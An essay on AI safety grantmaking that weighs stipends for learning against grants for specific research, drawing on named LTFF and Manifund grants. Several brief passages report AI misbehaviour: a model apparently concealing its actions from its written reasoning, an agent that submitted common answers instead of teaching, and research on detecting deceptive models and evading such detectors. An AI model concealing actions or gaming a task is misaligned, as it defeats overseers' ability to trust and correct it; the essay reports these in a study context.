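# Funding upskilling versus funding research outputs in AI safety grantmaking

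## What upskilling grants and output grants pay for

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and some give to individuals as well as organisations, through either upskilling grants or output grants. An upskilling grant pays for the time, tuition or equipment a person needs to acquire skills, and its main expected result is a more capable person. An output grant pays for a specified piece of work, such as a paper, dataset, tool or report, and the funder can judge the grant by that work. Both often take the form of a stipend, meaning the funder covers a person's living costs for a fixed period without employing them, so the two can look identical in a budget.

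Two funders have put many of their reasons for such grants on the public record: the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The fund pooled donations, and a committee of fund managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, decided on applications. One manager was assigned to each application and reviewed its budget. The committee's chair and the director of EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, then reviewed the grant's size. EA Funds puts the fund's lifetime total at more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

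The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026, and it takes no new applications, including for training, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Among the reasons given in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* is that other grantmakers now run large programmes in the same area. Some of those programmes make career transition grants, which are upskilling grants for people leaving another occupation to work on AI safety. Another reason is that some kinds of grants, including those to individuals, had caused the parent charity disproportionate legal trouble. The managers assigned three-quarters of the remaining money, about $3.7 million in total, to existing applicants and similar projects, and the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

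People who want money to learn can still apply to that successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It funds training for researchers or practitioners in its scope, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and no application deadline. However, the emphasis has moved away from training. When EA Funds announced the fund, it argued that the field already has a lot of support for developing people, including upskilling grants, and much less for starting new organisations. The fund had published no grants by 1 November 2026, so outsiders can't yet tell how often it will pay for training.

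Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, uses individual "regrantors" instead of such a committee. Donors delegate budgets to regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion. Manifund keeps a veto but says it will strongly defer to the regrantor's judgement. For each grant, it publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's written reasons. The LTFF, by contrast, let grantees remain anonymous and explained only a minority of its grants at any length.

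Manifund, which is still running in late 2026, lets anyone post a public proposal. In the first ten months of the year, donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects on the site. Only part of that was regranting. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 regrants to 201 projects up to mid-2026, totalling $5.1 million. That is an average of about $15,000 per regrant, though several regrantors can back the same project. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund asked donors for at least another $2 million, which would give ten to fifteen people a starting budget of $100,000 each.

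### Two grants of $50,000

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the LTFF's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists two six-month stipends of $50,000 that differ almost only in purpose. One paid Rusheb Shah to upskill in technical AI safety by working with researchers and studying independently. The other paid Joseph Bloom, who now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, to research circuits in decision transformers. A decision transformer is a neural network, built like a language model, that produces actions instead of words. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step of its computation.

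If both men had finished their six months with nothing to publish, Shah's grant could still have been a complete success, provided he had learned enough to do useful work afterwards. Bloom's would have looked like a failure, or at best a disappointment, because the fund had paid for findings about a particular kind of network.

Output grants to individuals also rest partly on a judgement of the person. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who evaluated Bloom's application, started from the work. Bloom had already found circuits in a decision transformer trained in a simple environment, and Larsen thought more research of that kind was neglected and relevant to safety. But Larsen also called Bloom a promising researcher, cited a reference that placed him among the top three participants in a training course, and considered what he would do without the money. Bloom's is still an output grant because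 the fund mainly expected research from it, and that research had a definite subject.

No comparable account exists for Shah, whose upskilling grant appears as a single line in a table. Bergal and colleagues published fifteen longer write-ups, but none concerns an individual's upskilling grant.

### The size of the grants

The same report covers 327 grants and $12.16 million in payouts, an average of about $37,000 per grant. These grants, made over sixteen months, account for roughly a third of all the money the LTFF ever gave. The fund approved half of the applications that passed an initial screening. Its remit was wider than AI safety, so the total includes work on pandemics, nuclear war and forecasting, as well as meetups and a novel.

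The smallest grant that the managers described as upskilling was $1,000 to Amrita Nair in July 2022. It paid for three months of study in technical AI safety as a test of fit, a trial to find out whether a person is suited to the work. The largest was $110,000 for an anonymous recipient to spend a year preparing for a job in the field. Length explains only some of the difference, since the monthly rates were about $330 and $9,200. The managers gave no reasons for either figure, but they generally set stipends by reference to what a person could earn in industry where they would be working, which probably explains part of the gap.

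### Mixed cases

Many of the fund's grants are harder to classify than Shah's or Bloom's. In November 2022, an anonymous recipient got $65,000 to spend six months moving into technical AI safety by working through a curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton and completing a project. The project is an output, but the published summary does not specify it, so a funder could hardly judge the grant by it. Because the stated aim is to move into the field, this is an upskilling grant, and more narrowly a career transition grant, with the project serving as practice.

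A smaller grant is closer to the boundary between upskilling and output. In March 2023, an anonymous mathematician with PhD-level training received $5,300 to spend three months learning machine learning, with the goal of replicating a paper in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Unlike an open-ended project, a replication can be checked against published results, and a successful one has some value to other researchers. But the findings were already in print, and the grantee left publishing any write-ups to a later stage. This grant also seems best classed as upskilling, because its main product would be someone who could do the next piece of work.

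Nair's second grant is harder to classify. Seven months after the $1,000 test of fit, the fund paid $5,000 for three more months of upskilling, this time through work on an experiment that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed. The managers called it upskilling, but they could just as accurately have called it a small research grant for an inexperienced researcher. Another recipient received $43,600 for seven months of independent interpretability research and upskilling in engineering, and it isn't clear from the summary which of the two the fund cared about more.

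PhD grants are also hard to classify, because doctoral students train by producing research. One anonymous student received $63,259 for a PhD on how to make neural networks easier to interpret. Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 to spend less time teaching during a PhD on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Herrmann's grant is closer to an output grant, because it paid for research time for someone already working on a defined topic. The anonymous student's grant could count as either, since a funder might want the thesis or the trained researcher. Most funders of doctoral students presumably want both.

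Naoya Okamoto received $7,500 for a university course in the mathematics of machine learning. This is clearly an upskilling grant, because the course teaches a skill and produces no research. Jeffrey Ohl received $6,557 for a single economics course at Harvard, to become a more competitive applicant to graduate school. That grant still counts as upskilling, but it fits the definition less neatly because it paid partly for knowledge and partly for a transcript entry.

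### Why a count depends on the classification

These decisions change the totals considerably. In Bergal and colleagues' table, the summaries of 25 grants include the word "upskill" in some spelling. These grants total about $748,000, or roughly 6 per cent of what the fund paid out. In 15 of them, however, the recipient also planned to do research, a project or writing. The other ten total about $385,000.

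A broader definition would raise the figure. Many recipients were funded to learn, though their grants weren't described as upskilling: one had $8,333 for two months of independent study in alignment, and Dan Valentine had $25,000 for a twelve-month move into technical alignment research. Including tuition and doctoral support would add more. The fund also gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for eight weeks. That grant is equal to over 40 per cent of the combined value of all 25 upskilling grants. It falls outside the definition used here, which covers money for a particular person's learning, but an estimate of how much the LTFF spent on developing talent would have to include it. No definition can capture every grant, because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly.

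Searching these summaries for the word "research" would not help tell the two kinds of grant apart, because the word often means study. The managers described Shah's grant as a "research stipend to upskill" and used the same term for the $110,000 year of preparation.

### The legal note on upskilling

The same usage appears in a short appendix to the report, a "special note on upskilling grants" that the fund's legal team asked the managers to include. The managers did not say why the lawyers wanted the note, but it was presumably because charities may spend money only on their charitable purposes, and paying the living costs of a private individual who need not deliver any finished work needs some explanation.

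One of the LTFF's charitable purposes is to encourage qualified and thoughtful people to think about global catastrophic risks, such as advanced AI, and to find solutions to them. The fund argues that paying such people to research subjects like AI alignment serves this purpose because they become more knowledgeable, or perhaps change career to work on the problem full-time.

On this reasoning, a grant can serve the fund's purpose even if its recipient never publishes anything, because getting a capable person to think seriously about the problem is part of that purpose. This is enough to show that a charity may make such grants, but the note contains no claim about whether they are a better use of money than paying for research.

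In a second appendix, on eligibility, Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, wrote that the LTFF's grants generally meet one of two criteria. Some support projects that the managers assess by their potential to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Others support people through conference travel, scholarships for online courses or time to develop skills, in the expectation that these people will do more good over their careers. Applicants for this career support had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk, and applicants for either kind of grant needed some evidence of the skills their proposed work or study required.

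### Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact

Like the LTFF, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder of AI safety, has paid for people to learn. For years it ran a separate programme for individuals, *Career development and transition funding*, which supported graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration. One of its examples of a suitable applicant was a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some interpretability projects. That case is almost the same as the $65,000 LTFF grant, and Coefficient Giving classed it as career development.

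It handed the programme over on 4 September 2026 to BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, and it now sends applicants there. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants fund people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000. Its Rapid Grants, of up to $20,000, cover smaller projects and exploration, and can also pay for a person's time and living costs.

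The terms on financial need have loosened. Coefficient Giving looked for applicants who could not get enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding was seriously restricted, and warned that it might turn down promising people who had equivalent support. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants do not have to show that they could not make the move without the grant. BlueDot asks what the money would change, such as whether they could start sooner or work full-time. Past output also helps applicants, because BlueDot regards a sample of relevant safety work as the most useful evidence of ability, though it will consider people who have none.

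Coefficient Giving still pays for training, but by funding the organisations that provide it. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals for courses, fellowships, bootcamps and mentorship schemes, and directs applicants with technical research projects elsewhere. An academic lab, for example, is unlikely to get general research funding from this programme but might get money for a mentorship scheme it hosts. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that "the line can be fuzzy" and tells unsure applicants to ask or just apply.

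## The case for paying people to learn

Fund managers and regrantors have mostly defended upskilling grants one at a time, so anyone who wants the general case has to piece it together from many short write-ups. It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety lacks capable people.
2. Money gets such people into the field sooner, or brings in some who would otherwise never arrive.
3. A paid trial is a cheap way to find out whether someone is suited to the work.
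4. A funder can pick out promising people before they have a record.

Therefore, paying selected people to learn is a good use of a funder's money.

The argument fails without the claims about scarcity and money. The other two claims can partly substitute for each other, since a funder can tolerate more bad choices when trials are cheap and needs fewer trials when it chooses well.

### Who is in short supply

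A shortage of researchers was already a stated reason for grants in 2019. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund manager Oliver Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, partly because he thought Flexman could become a strong generalist researcher, which he believed many important projects lacked. The same round included $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, where beginners work in teams on research questions. The camp's organisers wrote that plenty of young people wanted to do alignment research, but established researchers had no time to supervise them.

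Recent evidence supports the organisers. In late 2025 MATS Research, which now runs the SERI MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior people to train them. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and some of them expect demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years as AI takes over routine engineering. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has an interest in the finding that mentoring is scarce. But job advertisements also show more demand for senior people than for juniors. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counts 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had a senior title. The sample is small and leaves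 out the jobs, many of them senior, that organisations fill through their networks.

Newcomers have better prospects outside technical research. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists the people whom leaders of AI safety organisations find hardest to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several of those leaders thought that someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need to add only a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Kairos and Constellation, which announced a residency for generalists in 2026, argue that capable juniors could learn to fill generalist roles, but that existing fellowships push them towards research.

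So the first premise is true of experienced researchers, mentors and some kinds of generalist, but doubtful for beginners in technical research. Beginners can become mentors, so a funder who stopped training them would presumably worsen the shortage some years later. Until then, each new beginner competes for the same few supervisors. The hiring evidence favours career transition grants for people who already know how to run projects over study stipends for recent graduates.

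### Whether money changes what people do

A grant to Joar Skalse, which Habryka explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), best illustrates the claim that money speeds people up. Skalse was about to start the last year of a degree at Oxford and already planned to work on AI safety after graduating. The $10,000 was for computing power, conferences and living in Oxford during vacations, so that Skalse could do productive research "sooner than otherwise". The benefit was therefore some extra months of one person's work, and its value depends on how good that work would be. Habryka had reason to expect very good work, because Skalse had co-written a paper that Habryka ranked second among the previous year's writing on alignment.

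Grants can also keep people in the field. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in April 2019 after leaving a research organisation. The grant nominally paid for independent research, but Habryka said he recommended it because people who lose a job in a poorly paid field soon have to put short-term income ahead of learning and trying out other organisations, not because of the quality of McCaslin's research. With some months of living costs covered, McCaslin could look for the right role.

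Neither case shows what would have happened without the grant, and the most likely candidates for training are also the most likely to find money elsewhere. Joel Becker, who had a budget of about $50,000 as a Manifund regrantor, tried not to get too excited about ideas so obviously good that he strongly expected others to fund them. His example was career transition grants to medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. He preferred projects that other funders might miss because they were small, politically awkward or run by unknown people.

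Becker argues about who should pay to train olympiad medalists and leaves open whether the training is worthwhile. His argument works only if someone else pays. If every funder expects another to step in, the obvious candidate gets nothing. Becker knew about this problem and tried to ease it by making small grants to signal his interest. His reasoning is stronger now that BlueDot runs a dedicated career transition programme. But it poses a problem for the broader case for paying people to learn, because the more obvious someone's promise is, the less a particular funder's grant is likely to change.

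### The cost of training experienced engineers

The LTFF used a rule of thumb to set personal stipends. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place they planned to live, and compared the request with 70 per cent of that figure. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise, the manager considered an adjustment, and was more willing to lower a high request than to raise a low one. Caleb Parikh explained that the fund wanted people to be able to move into important work without a huge sacrifice, while saving money and deterring anyone who only wanted an easy income.

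The rule ties the size of an upskilling grant to what the trainee can already earn. Six months of training would cost $21,000 for a graduate who could make $60,000 a year and $70,000 for an engineer who could make $200,000, even if both studied the same textbooks. The engineer is closer to what employers say they want, so the rule makes training most expensive for the people with the strongest case for funding.

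The main defence of the rule is that a lower offer would lose these people to industry. Grantees also get no health insurance or office, and Habryka thought self-employed people should earn 20 to 40 per cent more than employees for that reason. However, Adam Gleave, a former LTFF manager who runs the research non-profit FAR AI and is a Manifund regrantor, would generally pay independent researchers less than staff at alignment organisations, because he expects people to get much more done where they have mentors. He was talking about research, but his reasoning seems to apply at least as well to people who are still learning.

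The amount requested could count against an applicant. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published composites of applications it had narrowly rejected, each based on one to three real ones. In one, a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies wanted $50,000 for six months of courses, interpretability experiments and interview preparation. That was half the engineer's old salary, well below the usual 70 per cent. The fund regularly offered applicants less than they asked for, but Parikh said that applicants' other options often made even a 20 per cent cut unattractive.

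### What a trial can reveal

Habryka explained the reason for short trials most clearly when he recommended $20,000 for Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg to spend three months testing whether she could write a novel about existential risk. He liked the three-month length because she could change course if it went badly. The same reasoning applies to Amrita Nair's $1,000 test of fit, which would have cost the fund very little even if it had failed completely.

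The managers could also investigate less when the stakes were low. In April 2019 Orpheus Lummis got $10,000 to study machine learning before a PhD, with a plan that included textbooks, a reading group and writing standard algorithms from scratch. Habryka was probably less confident about this grant than any other he recommended in that round. He had not looked closely at the reviews of Lummis's work, but the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm. He also thought beginners on a conventional academic path needed time to reflect, since they might otherwise go straight into making AI more capable, which he considered harmful on balance.

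A trial is only worth its cost, however, if somebody learns from it. Employers told MATS Research that three months in a fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some still wanted four-week work trials because they could see how a candidate worked in their own organisation. These trials would also let them screen four to five times as many people. An employer may learn more about a candidate by watching them work for a month than a funder learns from six months of private study. People who study alone can find out whether they enjoy the subject, which is useful, but they learn little about how they would do in a team.

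### Studying alone or in a programme

One reason to fund programmes instead of individual stipends is that programmes can provide mentors. When the LTFF gave SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022, Parikh justified the grant by saying that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research and often found a mentor only through a cold email or a chance meeting at a conference. The programme had many more qualified applicants than places, and Parikh believed it had substantially increased the number of mentored positions.

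He also saw a drawback. An internship can lead to a job at the same organisation, but MATS had fewer natural routes into a managed position, and many participants went on to ask the LTFF to fund independent work. Bergal and colleagues list seven grants whose summaries describe people continuing or following up their time at SERI MATS. These grants total about $461,000, more than the fund's main grant to the programme. Most of the seven were for research, which is partly a sign that the training worked, but a funder may end up paying more than the price of a place.

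Programmes do not automatically solve the shortage of mentors either. AI Safety Camp asked for a second grant in 2019, and the LTFF gave it $41,000 for 25 to 30 participants, or roughly $1,500 each. The organisers argued that guiding teams takes less of an expert's time than mentoring individuals. Habryka was more uncertain about this grant than about any other he recommended in that round. Participants in an earlier camp had all produced something, such as a paper or code, but he found no sign that alignment researchers had commented on any of it.

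The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) also reduces the cost by letting people keep their jobs. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos asked for $14,901 to run a 13-week course in Australia and New Zealand in early 2025, using the curriculum of ARENA, an established course for alignment engineers. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS and is a Manifund regrantor, gave the full amount. At the LTFF's usual rate, the same money would have bought less than six weeks of the $200,000 engineer's time. TARA later became a 14-week course that meets in person on Saturdays across the Asia-Pacific region, with teaching assistants and a final project.

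Kidd has given general reasons that fit this grant. In an online discussion about funding young researchers, he doubted that no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years were the right approach, even if he had far more money to give, unless recipients also had adequate mentorship, useful feedback and other support. His Manifund profile also invites proposals for AI safety community spaces outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London. These views probably lay behind the TARA grant, though this is an inference. A Saturday course with teaching assistants gives participants company and feedback at low cost, but it can't give them a reference from a senior researcher who has worked with them, which is what employers trust most.

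### Choosing people without a record

Stag Lynn received $23,000 in August 2019 to spend a year improving skills such as programming and game theory. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, was not yet sure which projects Lynn would pursue, but thought this was a better use of the year than finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. Habryka also supported the grant. Lynn had won a gold medal in the Latvian mathematics olympiad, and Habryka called success in such contests one of the best predictors of future progress on the core problems of AI safety. This was a judgement from experience, as he cited no study of how olympiad medalists had done in the field.

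The managers also relied heavily on personal connections. Lynn was living with Zhu at the time and doing odd jobs for him, which is why Zhu added Habryka's assessment to his own. Flexman lived in the same group house as Habryka, who admitted that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence. Both managers disclosed these ties, but funders who rely on personal connections will still tend to miss equally able people they don't know.

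A grant manager's personal knowledge of an applicant is still evidence. The employers who spoke to MATS Research trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a colleague's endorsement, more than credentials, interviews or publications. This supports the judgment of managers who knew their grantees well, but it also suggests that a stranger's application form is weak evidence. Skalse's grant was easier to justify than Lynn's or Flexman's because there was a paper to read.

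A track record also makes it easier to decide on career transition grants. Gleave gave Alex Lintz $38,952 through Manifund for work on communications strategy and support with a career transition. Lintz had done good work before, in Gleave's view, and had taken a career risk to start an organisation that did not succeed. Gleave regarded such failures as normal for founders and wanted Lintz to have "more shots on goal". The grant was partly retroactive, which Gleave would not usually support, but Lintz had expected funding in good faith and lost it for reasons outside his control. Money for past work cannot change that work, so the case for the grant rests on what Lintz does next and whether the grant encourages others to take similar risks. The grant is a good example of backing a person instead of a project, but because Lintz already had a track record, it does not show that funders can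 spot talent in people without one.

### What happened when money ran short

The LTFF raised its funding bar in late 2022, when donations fell for projects concerned with the long-term future. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year, assuming the managers had scored applications consistently. She did not say how many of those grants were for upskilling.

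The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, gives a better idea of where training stood. Managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and had reached 2.9 by the time of the post. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. He and his colleague Linchuan Zhang then drew applications from each band at random, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples. Several involved training or study:

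| Six-month budget at which the fund might pay | Example |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety, $7,500 |
| $5 million | A cybersecurity PhD graduate learning about AI safety while doing research, $50 an hour |
| $7.5 million | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to switch to agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and act, after an earlier upskilling grant without substantial results, $85,000 |
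| $10 million | A master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI, $75,000 |

The 2.9 threshold fell between the first two rows, so the physics student was the only one of the four the fund could count on funding. The upskilling applications ranked at different levels, and the physics student's was by far the cheapest of the three requests with a fixed price. A trial grant can also be inconclusive. The applicant in the third row had little to show for the earlier grant and now wanted a year's funding to try something else. However, these are a few invented cases, and the managers scored applications carefully only when they were close to the threshold.

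Zhang also described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university, with some interest in the field and above-average but not exceptional ability. They might want to take an introductory course, or to read and think about which catastrophic risks matter most before changing career. Zhang put the median application of this kind just above the old threshold of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so these beginners were among the first to miss out on funding when the bar rose.

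By November 2024, plain stipends for self-study had disappeared from the Long-Term Future Fund's published examples. *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists nine cases near the fund's threshold, mostly research by people with publications or other achievements, along with two doctoral grants and a talent programme in Southeast Asia. Applications for self-study may have fallen further below the threshold, or fewer people may have sent them, but we can't tell which from a list of borderline cases.

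## The case for paying for research outputs

A funder may want a paper because other people can use it, or because a good paper suggests that its author can do more good research. A funder with mainly the second reason is similar to one who pays for training. Both are interested in what the researcher will do later, so either could be satisfied with a project whose findings nobody uses.

The LTFF's $200,000 grant for Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, paid three engineers to build a particular product, so it resembles an output grant. But Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated it, was betting on the team rather than on play-money prediction markets, and wanted three engineers of roughly Google's standard to stay together and do work that mattered for the long-term future. A year later, Zhang thought the team was working fast but felt more confused about what the grant had achieved overall, so the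 grant had given better evidence about the engineers than about the value of their site.

Job applicants also use outputs as evidence. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Todd advises people moving into AI work to build a portfolio project they can show employers. A grant for such a project would pay for a specified piece of work, but its most important result might be that the grantee gets a job.

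### What a funder can check

The simplest argument for output grants is that the funder can inspect what the money bought. A small grant to Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb, is a good test of this. In 2023, Leech and a collaborator summarised every live project in AI safety. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech offered donors an update at three prices. The $8,000 version would buy 80 hours of work, with readers expected to correct mistakes in the comments. For $13,000, donors would get more checking and synthesis, and $17,000 would add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

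Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and is a Manifund regrantor, paid for the $8,000 version. He thought newcomers would benefit from a list of research areas with key links. He expected the cheap version to contain more errors, but thought readers would find most of them and that the expensive versions would have errors too. These reasons are almost entirely about the product and would have applied to any competent author.

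Richardson reports in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that the review eventually received $9,000 from Nanda and Ryan Kidd, $5,000 from Coefficient Giving and $12,000 from other donors. It came out on 29 December 2024, roughly on time. Leech wrote in his final report that only one entry had needed notable edits, and that a search of conference papers had not turned up as much neglected academic work as he had hoped. He dropped the polished report after comments from funders and put the surplus towards the 2025 edition.

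The new review got about half as many upvotes as the previous one. Richardson, who works at Manifund, would still have endorsed the grant knowing this, while Nanda was less convinced that it was a particularly good grant. They disagreed about the value of what the money had bought, but they could agree on exactly what that was.

Delivery is also a poor guide to quality. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, organises 800 links but took only about two hours per entry. One reader found that the entry on their own group's work gave three outputs the wrong titles, apparently invented by a language model, and cited a critique that did not exist. Still, a stranger could catch these mistakes because the review was published, whereas nobody can check six months of private study in the same way.

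Some research is too difficult for the funder to check. When the LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for mathematical work on alignment, Oliver Habryka had engaged little with the central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them to him simply. He relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to online discussions. The funder then judges the person, much as it would for an upskilling grant.

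### Accountability and the Turner grant

Habryka worried that some people apply for grants because they expect little supervision and think they can get away without much visible progress. Agreeing on an output should discourage them, since failing to produce it would be obvious. Habryka's answer was instead to pay grantees less than they would earn in industry, as the fund usually did, but this doesn't help the funder learn how a grantee spent the time.

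Past work can reassure a funder even when the funder doubts the next project. Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on alignment research, including shard theory, which describes a trained AI as a collection of drives that different situations activate. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's research, and wasn't much excited by shard theory or by Turner's earlier mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years.

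Habryka's main reason was that Turner did high-quality work in the directions he chose. Turner had also found more of interest in an approach that Habryka had expected to be fruitless. Habryka thought it more important to reward research that showed he had been at least partly wrong than research whose effects he could already predict. He also liked the more recent work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations.

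Habryka's argument is about Turner, but he uses Turner's research as evidence. The fund had already made Turner three smaller grants, worth $91,500 in total, so Habryka had plenty of work to judge. However, Habryka's reasoning makes it hard to say what would count against another grant. If good work in an unpromising direction is a reason to continue, a funder might never conclude that the direction has failed.

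### Larsen's two questions

Thomas Larsen took a different approach when assessing four researchers who wanted to continue a project they had begun at SERI MATS. He asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. Multiplying the two answers would give a rough expected value, although Larsen put no numbers on them.

The team wanted to detect dishonesty in AI systems by building on a method that searches a language model for a direction representing truth. For any statement q, the method looks for probabilities that satisfy P(q) + P(not q) = 1, because exactly one of the two should be true. The team proposed considering two statements at once, which adds constraints such as the fact that "p and q" cannot be more probable than p alone.

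Larsen was lukewarm on the first question. He thought the work might slightly improve monitoring, but he expected the detector to stop working if developers trained a model against it. A company could then discover that its system was deceptive without being able to fix it. He still saw some value in this, since a warning might help persuade people to stop making AI more capable.

On the second question, the team had done reasonable work at SERI MATS, where it had started a replication, but its application was not very specific and none of the four members had an established research record. Strong references, including one from the lead author of the original method, made Larsen much more enthusiastic. He was happy to give the team a chance and see how it did.

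A manager could have given the same reason for an upskilling grant. The team received $167,480, or about $42,000 per person, which is less than the $50,000 Rusheb Shah got to upskill. Although the money was for research, Larsen expected most of the benefit to come from examining models, looking at results and thinking of better ideas. The fund could not have specified that output in much detail, so it was less able to check the team's work than donors were to check Leech's review.

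### Learning by doing research

Paying people to do research may also train them better than paying them to prepare for it. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before they start learning through research, and warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code. By that standard, a six-month stipend for coursework is far too long, at least in interpretability, which Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone.

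However, his advice does not support asking complete beginners for deliverables. After the basics, he recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects of one to five days each, and tells people not to worry about choosing the best ones or producing anything public. Only then does he suggest more ambitious projects and practice at writing up. A beginner following this plan might have nothing for a funder to judge for two months, and one who had promised a paper would be tempted to skip the most useful practice.

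Beginners' projects can also be worth doing even when their outputs are weak. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a past participant thought the camp's projects were of lower quality than those at MATS. But the camp's participants were more junior and it was perhaps 50 times cheaper, so to this person it felt more like an early educational programme. A funder who judged the camp only by its papers would overlook most of its purpose.

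Nanda's own grants are consistent with his advice. He gave $7,900 to a project on stopping models from gaming their training objectives and $19,200 for MATS-linked research on subliminal learning. Judging from their titles and sizes, both appear to be output grants that could also train the people doing the work.

### Short timelines and AI agents

Research also produces results sooner than training does. If AI takes over a certain kind of research in three years, someone who first trains for six months has two and a half years to contribute. If that happens in one year, the training uses up half the available time, and if it happens in six months, the training leaves no time to contribute.

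*Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical…* (2025) assumes that an AI system could safely do alignment research fast enough to make human efforts obsolete, without saying whether this is true. On that assumption, it argues, research done now might keep some of its value, but "sufficiently short timelines devalue the training of new human researchers".

Recent work suggests that outside research can reach AI companies quickly. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* (2026) traces a technique that Anthropic used to examine its Claude Mythos model to a paper from December 2025. Within months, the company was using the technique to find signs, absent from the model's written reasoning, that the model was concealing its actions. This is good evidence for paying for research now, but it also supports funding training, because the paper came out of a MATS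 fellowship.

Others accept that time may be short but still want to train people. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) describes recruiting new researchers as a task with a deadline. It recommends selective training for people who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years, especially graduate students. A commenter thought undergraduates would often be the better choice over that period, since people with little experience had produced some of the field's best work.

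Todd told Qureshi (2026) that some forecasters with good track records gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would automate AI research that year. But he argues that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. He also thinks people without a background in AI can move into policy, communications or operations roles within a couple of months. If so, training for those roles leads to useful work much sooner than training for technical research.

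How AI agents affect the case for training depends on what people will do alongside them. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simple models. In the first, total research is the sum of human effort H and AI effort A, so a tenfold rise in A doesn't change the value of another unit of H. In the second, total research is H × A because people must direct and judge what the agents do, so the same rise makes each unit of H ten times as valuable and strengthens the case for training.

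The employers MATS interviewed seem to expect something closer to the second model. They said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. They also expect research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, to become more important.

Anthropic's experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers also suggest that people will need to supervise such agents. According to *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents outperformed humans fourfold, but their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it at production scale. One agent was supposed to teach another model mathematics but submitted the most common answers instead.

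These results also weaken the case for some output grants. If agents can run routine experiments cheaply, paying a junior researcher to run them for six months is probably a poor use of money. Short timelines are therefore a stronger reason to pay experienced people for results, and perhaps to fund brief training in how to judge research, than to fund output grants in general.

### The costs of asking for deliverables

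Funders who rely on past outputs will tend to support people who have already had a chance to produce some. Leech, now a regrantor himself, gave $10,000 to a philosopher who wanted to study how AI systems could acquire virtues, a project the usual funders had turned down. Leech had worked with the philosopher on two technical papers and had been impressed by the philosopher's experimental skill. He admitted that the proposal would have worried him if he had not known its author, so a stranger with the same proposal would probably have got nothing.

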